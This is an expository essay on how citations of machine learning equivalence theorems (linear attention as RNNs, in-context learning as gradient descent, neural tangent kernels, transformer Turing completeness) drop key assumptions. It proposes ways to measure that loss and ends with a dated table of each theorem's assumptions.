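# Measuring Lost Assumptions in Citations of Equivalence Theorems

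## What a theorem can lose when it is cited

Machine learning theory contains many proofs that one kind of neural network is equivalent to another system, such as a recurrent network, a kernel method or a step of gradient descent. Each proof rests on assumptions. Later authors usually cite the result in a sentence or less, and may leave out the assumptions. One could measure how often this happens.

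Transformers and recurrent neural networks (RNNs) provide an example. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, its attention layers compute a weighted average over other tokens. In the standard version, the softmax function sets the weights by taking the exponential of a similarity score for each pair of tokens and dividing by the total. An RNN instead reads one token at a time and carries forward a hidden state, ordinarily a block of numbers of fixed size, which must hold all the information it keeps about earlier tokens.

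*Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas et al., 2020) showed that transformers and RNNs coincide under two conditions. First, the similarity score must be a product of two finite feature vectors, one per token, instead of an exponential (this is "linear attention"). Second, each token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens (this is "causal masking"). The layer then depends on the past only through two running sums, which are the hidden state of an RNN.

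Here are two sentences that a later paper might contain, both invented:

- "A recurrent network can compute attention that omits the softmax."
- "Transformers are recurrent networks."

The second leaves out linear attention, so a reader who knows nothing else will wrongly infer that an ordinary language model squeezes everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) shows that a text-generating transformer with softmax fits the recurrent description only if the state may grow by one entry per token. For the open model LLaMA-2-7B, it puts the memory for that state at 0.15 gigabytes for 256 tokens and 2.18 gigabytes for 4,096. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by expanding the exponential as an infinite series, which gives an infinite sum of recurrent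 networks. Linear attention is a single term of that sum. The hidden state of the *n*-th network has $d^n$ rows, where *d* is the length of the vectors that attention compares. With *d* = 64, the third network needs 262,144 rows.

The second invented sentence is true if "recurrent network" includes networks whose state grows or is infinite. Katharopoulos and colleagues remark that their formulation covers softmax attention "in theory", though the exponential needs an infinite-dimensional feature vector, which makes an exact linear version infeasible. The mistake is to infer from "recurrent" that the network uses fixed memory and constant computation per token. Whether a missing assumption does harm therefore depends on what the citing author or the reader concludes from the sentence.

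The first invented sentence is also incomplete, because it omits the causal mask. In an encoder such as BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, tokens also attend to later tokens, so the left-to-right recurrence does not describe the computation. Since a sentence can keep one assumption and lose another, any count has to record each assumption separately.

### The terms

An *equivalence theorem* is a proved statement that two systems compute the same function, or have the same power or training behaviour, under listed assumptions. There are three kinds:

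- An *exact* equivalence holds for every finite model in a class. Example: every causally masked linear attention layer is an RNN.
- An *asymptotic* equivalence holds only in a limit. Example: as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, training by gradient descent becomes kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel, as Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved. (A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are.)
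- A *constructive* equivalence asserts that specially chosen weights exist with which one system simulates the other. Example: von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights for a linear attention layer that make one pass through it identical to one step of gradient descent on a squared-error loss.

A hurried author is likely to drop a different part of each kind of equivalence theorem. With an exact equivalence it is the class of models, with an asymptotic one it is the limit, and with a constructive one it is the qualification that the theorem only proves existence. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) based their critique in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* on this last qualification. They distinguished the claim that, for a given task, *some* transformer weights reproduce gradient descent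 from the claim that *any* weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so on any well-defined task. The construction supports only the first claim.

A *qualifier* is a word or clause in a citing sentence that states an assumption or limit of the cited result, such as "linear", "causally masked" or "in the infinite-width limit". *Qualifier loss* is the absence from a citation of an assumption that the cited theorem needs for the claim being made. For example, Jacot and colleagues assume an activation function with a bounded second derivative, but they add that the smoothness conditions mainly simplify the proofs and do not seem strictly necessary. A citation that omits these conditions loses very little, but one that omits infinite width leaves out an assumption the theorem depends on. Later proofs can also show that a theorem holds under weaker assumptions, so coders should check each citation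 against an *assumption list*, a dated list of the theorem's assumptions.

The *citing sentence* is the sentence that contains the reference to the cited work. The *citation context* is all the text in the citing paper that describes that work, and it may run further. Lauscher, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *MULTICITE*, had trained annotators mark 12,653 citation contexts in 1,193 computational linguistics papers. Most contexts were one sentence long, but some ran to as many as 14. (They deliberately picked papers that discuss the cited work in many places, so long contexts are probably commoner in their collection than elsewhere.)

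*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024), a paper on tracing a language model's predictions back to its training data, ties the kernel theory to infinite-width networks in its background section. It then states the equivalence with two conditions, that the network is sufficiently wide and fully connected and that it is randomly initialized. The paper warns only in the next sentence that the theory does not carry over directly to language models, because they start from pretrained weights and use prompts. A coder who read single sentences would miss this warning and could judge the paper unfairly.

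A *reporting citation* tells the reader what the cited work found or proved, rather than only naming the work or using its method. Only reporting citations can fairly be counted as keeping or losing an assumption. An author who writes "we use the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues" doesn't need to list any conditions. The labels Lauscher and colleagues used for the purpose of a citation partly help to identify reporting citations. "Uses" picks out borrowed methods, but "Background" covers both bare mentions and reports of results, so a coder would have to split it.

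The *retention rate* of an assumption is then

$$R_a = \frac{\text{reporting citations that state assumption } a}{\text{all reporting citations}}.$$

Suppose there are 40 reporting citations of the linear attention result, of which 30 mention linear attention and 12 mention causal masking (these numbers are invented). The retention rates are then 75% and 30%. *Drift* is a fall in the retention rate over time or over successive steps of citation. For example, if the rate for linear attention fell from 75% among papers that cite the theorem directly to 50% among papers that learned of it from a *survey* (a review article that summarises a literature), the drift would be 25 percentage points. *Kappa* measures how much two coders agree beyond chance.

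Citations sometimes keep a theorem's qualifiers. Mongaras and Larson keep the word "linear" when they cite Katharopoulos and colleagues for the point that linear attention "can be interpreted as an RNN". But a few hand-picked examples can't show how often qualifiers are kept or dropped.

### Why the loss matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Equivalence theorems appeal to them because, if a network is equivalent to a kernel machine or a recurrent system, they can apply decades of existing mathematics to it. A researcher who has only seen the theorem stated without its assumptions may apply that mathematics to a model the theorem doesn't cover and take the results as fact.

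Kernel methods are the clearest case. Interpretability researchers mostly want to find learned features, internal quantities that come to track something meaningful during training. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the infinite-width limits of the standard and kernel parametrizations (ways of scaling weights and learning rates) cannot learn features. In the paper's word-embedding experiment, the kernel limit placed US cities and states essentially at random, while networks that learn features separated the two groups. A researcher who took "wide networks are kernel machines" at face value would be looking for learned features with a theory whose limit, on this account, has none.

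*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) challenges that account by defining features so that they do evolve during training in the same limit. Each neuron's contribution vanishes, but the contributions of infinitely many neurons add up. Jacot and colleagues made a related remark about hidden layers in 2018. The claim "no features in the kernel limit" therefore needs a qualifier stating which definition of a feature is meant.

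Researchers can still use kernel tools on ordinary networks. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) computed the kernel of finite, trained models and tested whether its leading directions line up with known features. In a small network trained on modular addition, one group of directions scored 26.53 out of a possible 28 for overlap with the features the network is known to use, against 1.80 for random vectors. On the language model Gemma-3-270M, the method recovered grammatical features better than a standard baseline. Lin states that these models lie outside the regime of the theorem and calls the main hypothesis a conjecture, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

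The problem of memory arises again in control theory, the engineering study of how inputs steer a system. Its classical methods assume a state of fixed size. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) instead takes a language model's state to be the whole token sequence so far, which grows with every token, and therefore needs new definitions. The classical assumption fits better in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025), which concerns Mamba, a family of models with a hidden state of fixed dimension. (Even there, the matrices that update the state change with the input, unlike those of a textbook linear system.) Work connecting the two fields is growing, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that treats language models as dynamic systems in a state-space framework. An engineer with "transformers are RNNs"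 in mind could easily apply a result about Mamba to a softmax transformer, which lacks the fixed-size state the result relies on.

Citations of automata theory can lose the assumption of a causal mask. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads symbols, and researchers have long extracted automata from RNNs to explain them. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, adapted the technique to BERT-style encoders, which have no causal mask. They treat the model's summary vector for a string as the state, and concede that adding a token produces only a "simulation" of a transition. They judge the extracted automaton by how often it classifies strings as the transformer does. High agreement is decent evidence about which strings the model accepts, but a reader who believed that all transformers are recurrent would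 probably also take it as evidence that the model steps through states, which it is not.

Constructive theorems can mislead in the same way. Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's predictions change with the order of the examples in its prompt, whereas full-batch gradient descent gives the same result in any order. Someone who explained the model's behaviour as "really" gradient descent would miss this sensitivity to order.

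### Faults that are not qualifier loss

A wrong bibliographic entry is a different fault from a lost assumption, and currently a more notorious one. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, relays a count of at least 53 papers with a fabricated reference accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The conference accepted 24.52% of main-track papers (Fortune, 2026). The count doesn't measure how often citations drop qualifiers, because a reference can be correct or garbled whether or not the sentence citing it keeps them. It does suggest that reviewers at a selective venue miss faults that a library search would expose, so one shouldn't expect them to catch a missing assumption reliably.

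A citation can also contradict its source, as in a third invented sentence: "Katharopoulos and colleagues gave exact softmax attention a recurrent state of fixed size." They wrote that this is infeasible. Qualifier loss is an omission, and the sentence that remains may be true on a generous reading, but this sentence is false on any reading. The line between qualifier loss and contradiction is not always sharp. An author who writes "transformers are recurrent networks" crosses it by adding "and so need only constant memory."

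The source itself can also overclaim. Von Oswald and colleagues chose a title without conditions, although in the text they expect their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". A citing author who repeats such a title has still lost the assumption, because coders compare the citation with the theorem, not with the title. But the omission began in the cited paper, and the remedy may lie there too. Coders should therefore record separately whether the cited paper's own title or abstract leaves the assumption out. The title of the 2020 paper on linear attention includes it. That title opens with the words of the second invented sentence, apart from an abbreviation, but its subtitle names linear attention, so an author who repeats only the opening words is responsible for dropping that qualifier.

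(A faulty proof is yet another matter. Wang (2025), in *A note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem*, reports a mistake in the proof of a theorem with more than 19,000 citations. If Wang is right, even an author who copied every assumption faithfully was citing a flawed proof.)

### What evidence there is

Searches of arXiv and the web up to October 2026 found no published audit that codes citations of equivalence theorems assumption by assumption. One may exist under another name, but for now no retention rate is available for any of the theorems above. The closest work may be a quality check in *Re$^2$Math* (2026), a benchmark for finding the theorem that a step in a proof requires. One annotator reviewed 120 theorem citations and judged, among other things, whether the citation supplied a real tool for the proof (110 did) and whether the stored record pointed to the right source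 (116 did). The listed checks did not include whether the citing paper restated the theorem's assumptions.

We therefore have to rely on other kinds of evidence. The theorems themselves show what a citation can leave out. Experts have also collected misreadings of related results. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) covers the Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem and the universal approximation theorem, both of which concern what networks can represent. Such collections show that misreadings occur, but they don't count correct citations, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Hand-coded audits in other fields do provide rates, but for other kinds of claim.

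Automated measures cover far more citations but in less detail. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) applies one to 13 million pairs of sentences and reports a "telephone effect". When an intermediate paper describes a finding loosely, later papers that cite both it and the original describe the original even less faithfully. We would expect this pattern if qualifiers were lost along the way, but the measure scores how faithfully papers report findings in general, not whether they keep the word "linear". Finally, trials of reporting checklists are relevant to whether a standard statement of assumptions would help, but they also come from outside the literature on equivalence theorems.

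## What the equivalence theorems assume, and what fails without each assumption

Counting lost assumptions requires a list of everything each theorem assumes. Some assumptions appear only in the definitions, so the list must cover those as well as the conditions in the theorem's statement. The best guide to whether an assumption matters is a second result showing what happens without it. Such results exist for linear attention, infinite width and unlimited numerical precision.

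### Linear attention as a recurrent network

An attention layer turns each token into three vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. With a causal mask, the output at position *t* is an average of the values so far, weighted by how similar the current query is to each key:

$$y_t^\top=\frac{\sum_{j\le t}\mathrm{sim}(q_t,k_j)\,v_j^\top}{\sum_{j\le t}\mathrm{sim}(q_t,k_j)}.$$

Softmax attention uses $\mathrm{sim}(q,k)=\exp(q^\top k/\sqrt{D})$, where *D* is the length of the query and key vectors. Katharopoulos and colleagues instead take a similarity that factorises, $\mathrm{sim}(q,k)=\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ turns a vector into *C* features. Since $\phi(q_t)$ is the same in every term, it comes out of both sums:

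$$y_t^\top=\frac{\phi(q_t)^\top S_t}{\phi(q_t)^\top z_t},\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)v_t^\top,\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t).$$

The matrix *S* and the normaliser *z* both start at zero and together form the RNN's hidden state. If the keys, values and features all have length 64, the state is 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 numbers, however long the text. A softmax layer of the same size stores 128 numbers per token (a key and a value), so it stores more than the RNN from the 33rd token onward.

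The theorem requires the similarity to have a *finite* feature map. Calling this assumption "linear" is slightly misleading, because the similarity may be nonlinear. For instance, the squared product $(q^\top k)^2$ has an exact feature map with $D^2$ features.

The exponential has none. Take one-dimensional queries and keys, each either 0 or 1, and ignore the scaling by $\sqrt{D}$. The four similarities form the matrix

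$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&e\end{pmatrix}.$$

A single feature could only produce a matrix whose rows are multiples of each other, and these rows are not. The same thing happens at every size. With *C* features, any table of similarities has rank at most *C* (at most *C* of its rows are independent). Now take *C* + 1 distinct queries and the keys 0, 1, …, *C*. The entry for query $a_i$ and key *j* is $(e^{a_i})^j$, which makes the table a Vandermonde matrix, and a Vandermonde matrix with distinct $a_i$ has full rank *C* + 1. So *C* features are too few, whatever *C* is. (Multiplying the similarities by a factor that depends only on the query would cancel in the average, but it doesn't change the rank.)

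This argument rules out an exact state of this particular form for vectors of real numbers, but it doesn't rule out approximations. It also doesn't strictly apply on a computer, where a vector of 64 sixteen-bit numbers has at most $2^{1024}$ possible values, because any finite set of vectors has an exact feature map with one feature per vector. Such a state would be too large to store, but the example shows that assumptions interact, since the claim that no finite state exists depends on assuming unlimited precision.

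Without the causal mask, the layer loses its left-to-right recurrence, but the amount of computation still grows only in proportion to the sequence length. This is because the two sums run over the whole sequence, so the layer can compute them once and reuse them for every query. A third condition, that similarities be non-negative, prevents the terms in the denominator from cancelling to zero. Katharopoulos and colleagues use a feature map with positive entries in their experiments, and a citation that leaves this out does not mislead readers.

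An author who drops the word "linear" has some support in the original paper, where Katharopoulos and colleagues at one point claim that "any transformer layer with causal masking" can be written in recurrent form.

### Linear attention as gradient descent

Another theorem about linear attention concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. von Oswald and colleagues consider a prompt of *N* tokens, each of which joins an input $x_i$ to its answer $y_i$, followed by a test input. They compare the layer with a linear model $y=Wx$ that starts from weights $W_0$. One step of gradient descent on the average squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, changes those weights by

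$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

The construction makes attention compute the same sum. It sets the layer's weights so that each token's key and query are its input *x*, its value is the prediction error $W_0x_i-y_i$, and the layer multiplies its output by $\eta/N$. Without softmax, the layer then adds to the answer slot of token *j*

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j=-\Delta W x_j .$$

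This applies the gradient step to the data instead of the weights. If the test token's answer slot starts as $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$, it ends as $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$, and flipping the sign gives the updated model's prediction.

The derivation requires attention without softmax, which would replace the product $x_i^\top x_j$ with a normalized exponential, so the sum would no longer be this gradient. Each token must contain both an input and its answer, or no single token could supply the error. The layer must also leave the test token out of its keys and values, since otherwise the placeholder answer would enter the sum as if it were data. (Von Oswald and colleagues drop this condition when $W_0$ is close to zero.) The factor $\eta/N$ depends on the number of examples, but that matters less because a layer with a fixed factor still takes a gradient step, only a larger one when the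 prompt is longer.

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) names much the same limits in this line of work: linear regression tasks, joined tokens and weights of a special form. It also criticizes an older, looser link between linear attention and gradient descent for leaving the loss function and dataset unspecified.

Von Oswald and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions. They proved that an earlier attention layer, with or without softmax, can copy each answer into the token that holds its input. When they trained a two-layer model with inputs and answers in separate tokens, it matched one step of gradient descent, not two, which is consistent with the first layer doing the copying. They couldn't get this to train with linear attention in both layers and had to put softmax back into the first. So a model without joined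 tokens may in practice also need attention that isn't strictly linear.

They also tested whether training produces the construction. They trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten examples each and found that rescaling the trained weights was enough to recover it. With several layers the match was looser. The trained models outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps and matched gradient descent only once it included a correction for the curvature of the loss. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) has such a modification in its title ("preconditioned" means that a matrix rescales the gradient before each step). For trained models, "gradient descent" without further description is therefore already a simplification.

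These results do not establish what a pretrained language model does, as Shen and colleagues point out. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their models on sequences that were regression problems, while a language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. Shen and colleagues argue that using "transformer" and "in-context learning" for both is misleading.

Of their other arguments, the one about sparsity is weaker than the one about training. They calculate that, at the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. But only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, as von Oswald and colleagues note, so one can mix the rows of the key matrix, undo the mixing in the query matrix, and fill in many of the zeros without changing what the layer computes.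 The argument about training is that the language model GPT-J keeps roughly the same in-context ability over a stretch of training in which its weights go on changing, which would be surprising if the ability depended on one exact setting of the weights.

Shen and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing prompting and fine-tuning directly. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuned a copy on the same examples, and compared the ten tokens each version ranked highest. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the top ten tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. On one news classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

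This is good evidence against the claim that prompting amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on some small model inside the large one, since Shen and colleagues could test only a couple of guesses about where such a model might be. They also concede that the universal claim they attack may be too strong, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis. A citation therefore needs the qualifier "some weights exist", or "trained on regression tasks" if it refers to the experiments.

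### Infinite width

The kernel theorem of Jacot and colleagues has a part that needs no limit at all. Let $f_t(x)$ be a network's output for input *x* at time *t* in training, let $\theta_p$ be its weights, and let gradient descent take infinitesimally small steps. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,d_t(x_i),\qquad \Theta_t(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f_t(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{\partial f_t(x')}{\partial\theta_p},$$

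where $d_t(x_i)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on training example *i*. The function $\Theta_t$ is the neural tangent kernel. It tells us how much a training step on one input moves the output on another. This equation holds for a network of any width, but the kernel is random at the start and changes as the weights change, so it is hard to use.

In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is not random at initialization and stays constant throughout training. For squared-error loss, the equation can then be solved exactly. The claim that "gradient descent on a network is regression with a fixed kernel" therefore depends on the width assumption, but "gradient descent moves a network along a kernel" is true at any width. A coder who marked both claims as missing the width assumption would be wrong about the second.

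Besides infinite width, the theorem assumes that the network is fully connected, that its weights start as independent Gaussian random numbers, and that each layer divides its input sum by the square root of the layer's width. Most citations that keep "infinite width" could easily drop this scaling condition, even though it matters a great deal.

A network with one hidden layer of *n* neurons shows why. If we divide its output by $\sqrt n$, the gradient for each neuron's input weights has size about $1/\sqrt n$, so a training step moves each neuron by about $1/\sqrt n$. Each neuron then changes the output by about $1/\sqrt n\times1/\sqrt n=1/n$, and all *n* together change it by about 1. The network learns although no single neuron moves appreciably. If we instead divide the output by *n* and multiply the learning rate by *n* to compensate, each neuron moves by about 1, its effect on the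 output is about 1/*n*, and the total is again about 1. Both limits have infinite width, but in the second the neurons change, and so does the kernel.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu generalised this calculation to deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They describe each way of scaling a network with three kinds of exponent, which set how the weights, their random starting values and the learning rate depend on width. Some choices make training diverge, and others leave the network unchanged by training. They proved that every remaining choice has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

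Under the standard parametrization, an infinitely wide network behaves as a kernel machine because the learning rate must be proportional to 1/width to keep training stable. The maximal update parametrization allows a learning rate that doesn't shrink with width, and the network learns features. So "infinitely wide networks are kernel machines" is false as a general statement, and a citation must name the scaling as well as the infinite width.

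The forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* explains the two scalings well, but is wrong that only the last layer's weights change noticeably in the kernel limit. Jacot and colleagues remark that the hidden layers also learn collectively, and this learning contributes its own term to the limiting kernel.

Finite networks depart from the theorem by amounts that depend on the task. In the comments on another forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, the post's author relays a study that trained networks of ordinary width and compared them with their own tangent kernels. The kernel version's accuracy was lower by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on small photographs and 18% on a subset of the larger image collection ImageNet. Widening the networks narrowed the gap without closing it. This is a second-hand account in a comment thread, so the exact figures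 deserve some caution, but the pattern fits the theory. (The same author began by writing that kernel models can't transfer learning between tasks "at all" and, after an exchange with a reader, retreated to "the minimal amount".)

Two further conditions are easy to miss because they concern the order of limits. Training time and depth must both stay fixed while width grows. Yang and Hu mention a toy model with a large learning rate that leaves the kernel regime after a time proportional to the logarithm of the width. They note that this doesn't contradict their theorem, which covers only fixed times. On depth, according to the second forum post, the kernel stabilizes only if the ratio of depth to width goes to zero.

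Later papers have removed other conditions. Yang and Hu use ordinary finite steps of gradient descent and require less smoothness of the activation function than earlier papers did. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) covers infinite-width limits for any architecture and for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Omitting "fully connected" from a citation therefore overstated the known result in 2018 but is mostly harmless now. With adaptive optimisers, though, the conclusion also changes, since the paper contrasts feature learning with an "operator" regime instead of a kernel one.

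### Unlimited precision

A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a finite set of states and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. A class of systems is Turing complete if it can compute anything a Turing machine can. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves that transformers are Turing complete by building, for any given Turing machine, a transformer that imitates it, so the equivalence is constructive.

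Their transformer generates one output per step of the machine, recording the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading. To produce the next output, the first decoder layer uses these to look up which symbol the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters. The next layer computes the machine's new tape position from its history of moves. Another layer finds the machine's last visit to that cell and copies the symbol it wrote then, which the cell still holds. The transformer reconstructs any cell it needs from the record of past steps, so it never stores the tape.

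The whole construction takes one encoder layer and three decoder layers. Its vectors have length 2*s* + 4*a* + 11 for a machine with *s* states and *a* symbols, so a machine with five states and three symbols needs vectors of length 33. The number of weights doesn't grow with the input. Something else has to, and the assumptions say what:

- All numbers are fractions of arbitrary precision. The proof needs this mainly to store and compare positions.
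- Attention is "hard". It puts all its weight on the best match and splits the weight equally in a tie, whereas softmax always gives every token some weight.
- Each token carries a code for its position.
- The transformer may generate as many intermediate outputs as it likes before answering.
- The layers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Pérez and colleagues left open whether these are essential.

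The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) label the statement "Transformers are Turing-complete!!!1" as "too informal" and replace it with one that names hard attention, position codes and intermediate steps. Even this replacement, written to restore the missing qualifiers, omits the assumption about precision.

Pérez and colleagues themselves showed that the transformer is not Turing complete at fixed precision. Without position codes, its output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in the input. It can't tell "ab" from "aabb", so it can't decide whether a string has an even number of a's. Fixed precision allows only finitely many position codes, so adding one to each symbol just gives a larger alphabet, and the output still depends only on the proportions of the symbols in that alphabet.

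Real computers have finite precision, so Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, let the number of bits grow only with the logarithm of the input length. This is enough to number the positions; for a million tokens, it is 20 bits times some constant. They proved that such a transformer, answering without intermediate steps, can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰. These are problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed depth, a size polynomial in the input length, and gates that may take a majority vote. A transformer is limited in the same way because it has a fixed number of layers, whatever the input, and does the work within each layer in parallel.

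This class is far short of Turing completeness. A Turing machine whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length can solve every problem in it, and some problems provably need more memory.

The computational power a model gains from intermediate steps depends on how many it takes. Suppose the model writes *t* tokens before answering an input of length *n*. Storing each token takes a fixed number of bits, and computing the next one from the input and the earlier tokens takes only logarithmic memory. The whole process therefore needs about *t* + log *n* memory. If *t* is only logarithmic in *n*, the model stays within logarithmic memory and gains little.

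In the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) adapted the proof by Pérez and colleagues to the decoder-only transformers that language models use. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that they had to change the architecture slightly. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, not to itself, and the layers may project their input before normalising it. The modified transformer generates one token per machine step, and in a polynomial number of steps it can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

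"Transformers are Turing complete" and "transformers can't go beyond constant-depth circuits" are both fair summaries of proved theorems, but they contradict each other when stated without the theorems' conditions. Intermediate steps are probably the most important of these conditions, so a citation that mentions arbitrary precision but not the steps omits the one that matters more. A transformer with logarithmic precision can solve every polynomial-time problem if it is allowed intermediate steps, but only problems in TC⁰ if it isn't.

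The older theorem for RNNs, which Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s, uses precision to store memory. An RNN can't look back at its past steps, so the proof stores all of its memory in a single number. It encodes a string of bits in base 4, with the digit 3 for a one and the digit 1 for a zero, so that simple arithmetic can read or remove the first digit. Each stored symbol takes two more bits of precision. A transformer needs precision only to number its steps, which takes far fewer bits. This difference matters when a proof relies on another theorem. One 2020 proof that transformers are Turing complete first shows that a transformer can simulate an RNN and then invokes the RNN theorem, so it also requires the higher precision. A paper that cites such a result can omit an assumption that is stated only in the underlying theorem.

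### Why the list needs dates

In June 2025, *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* claimed that a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits can simulate any Turing machine. This contradicted researchers who had proved transformers Turing complete but had argued by 2019 that the result fails at fixed precision. The new proof uses Post machines, computers whose only memory is a queue, which they read at the front and write at the back. The transformer's context window (the stretch of text it can attend to) acts as the queue, and the tape circulates through it. A window of length *s* then gives exactly the power of a Turing machine with memory proportional to *s*. Earlier proofs had suggested that the window must grow with the machine's running time, which can be vastly larger than its memory use.

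It isn't obvious how this fits with the 2019 argument. A likely explanation is that running out of position codes does less damage with a queue, because the model has to find the front but never a numbered cell in the middle.

A May 2026 paper on low-precision softmax transformers gives constructions that use ordinary softmax and need very little precision. The number of bits for the attention weights grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the bound on time or memory. For a bound of a million steps, that is a constant times a number between four and five. These constructions therefore don't assume hard attention, but they still need precision to grow slowly with the bound.

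Then in September, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) stated a theorem that no fixed-precision transformer is Turing complete. The theorem concerns a single fixed model handling inputs of unbounded length, and it excludes a class of "non-converging" Turing machines, which the paper says includes a large portion of practical ones. This theorem and the June 2025 theorem can't both be true of the same objects. Either the two papers define a fixed-precision transformer differently or one of the proofs has a gap. Different definitions seem more likely, since the 2025 result lets the context window grow with the memory a problem needs. The entry for October 2026 should be "contested".

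As an invented example, a paper might state "Transformers are Turing complete" and cite the 2019 paper. If it was published in 2020, the sentence omits a condition then known to be necessary, and a reader who applied it to a model on ordinary hardware would have been wrong. If it was published in early 2026, its author could defend the sentence, at least on precision, by citing the 2025 theorem, though that defence is weaker by October.

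Pérez and colleagues did not prove the result for fixed precision, so citing them for it is a mistake whatever later theorems show. For each omitted assumption, coders therefore need to check both whether the sentence misreports what the cited paper proved and whether the claim was false given what was known when the citing author wrote. Only the second answer can depend on when the citing paper was written.

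The cited paper can also change between versions. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), the journal version, adds the words "with hard-attention" to the abstract, which the 2019 version lacked. It also requires every decoder output to represent a letter of a finite alphabet, so the outputs cannot carry unlimited information. Neither abstract mentions precision, although the journal version lists it as a keyword. Anyone who worked from the 2019 abstract had fewer stated assumptions to copy, so the assumption list should record which version it describes.

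Softmax is the entry to watch for in-context learning. The full title of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers "may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent", which would extend the result from linear attention and regression to softmax and classification. The "may" is also a qualifier that a later citation can drop.

Each entry in an assumption list then needs to give the assumption, what follows without it, its status, and the date that status was judged. The table below gives these as of October 2026. "Needed" means that a counterexample or an impossibility result is known, or that the conclusion plainly doesn't follow without the assumption. "Open" means that the proof uses the assumption, but nobody has settled whether it is necessary.

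| Theorem and kind | Assumption | Without it | Standing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention is an RNN; exact (Katharopoulos and colleagues) | Similarity has a finite feature map ("linear attention") | No exact finite state of this form; softmax needs a growing one | Needed |
| | Causal mask | Outputs depend on later tokens, so there is no left-to-right recurrence | Needed |
| | Non-negative similarity | The denominator can reach zero | Technical |
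| Attention performs a gradient step; constructive (von Oswald and colleagues) | No softmax | The layer no longer computes this gradient; trained models match less closely | Needed for the exact result; extensions to softmax under study |
| | Each token joins an input to its answer | An earlier layer must copy the answers across | Removed in the same paper, at the cost of a layer |
| | Test token left out, or starting weights near zero | The placeholder answer enters the sum as data | Needed |
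| | Specially chosen weights | Nothing follows about pretrained language models | Needed; Shen and colleagues call the wider claim open |
| Training is kernel gradient descent; asymptotic (Jacot and colleagues) | Infinite width | The kernel changes during training | Needed for a fixed kernel |
| | Scaling by the square root of the width | Infinitely wide networks can learn features instead | Needed |
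| | Fixed depth and training time | The network can leave the kernel regime | Needed |
| | Fully connected network, plain gradient descent | Similar limits exist; adaptive optimisers change the form of the result | Largely removed by 2023 |
| | Smooth activation function | Little is known to fail | Weakened in 2020 |
| Transformers simulate Turing machines; constructive (Pérez and colleagues) | Arbitrary precision | The construction of 2019 fails at fixed precision | Contested since 2025 |
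| | Unlimited intermediate steps | With logarithmic precision and no steps, only TC⁰ | Needed |
| | Hard attention | The original proof can't pick out single positions | Removed by 2026, with slowly growing precision |
| | Position codes | Only the proportions of symbols matter | Needed in this architecture |
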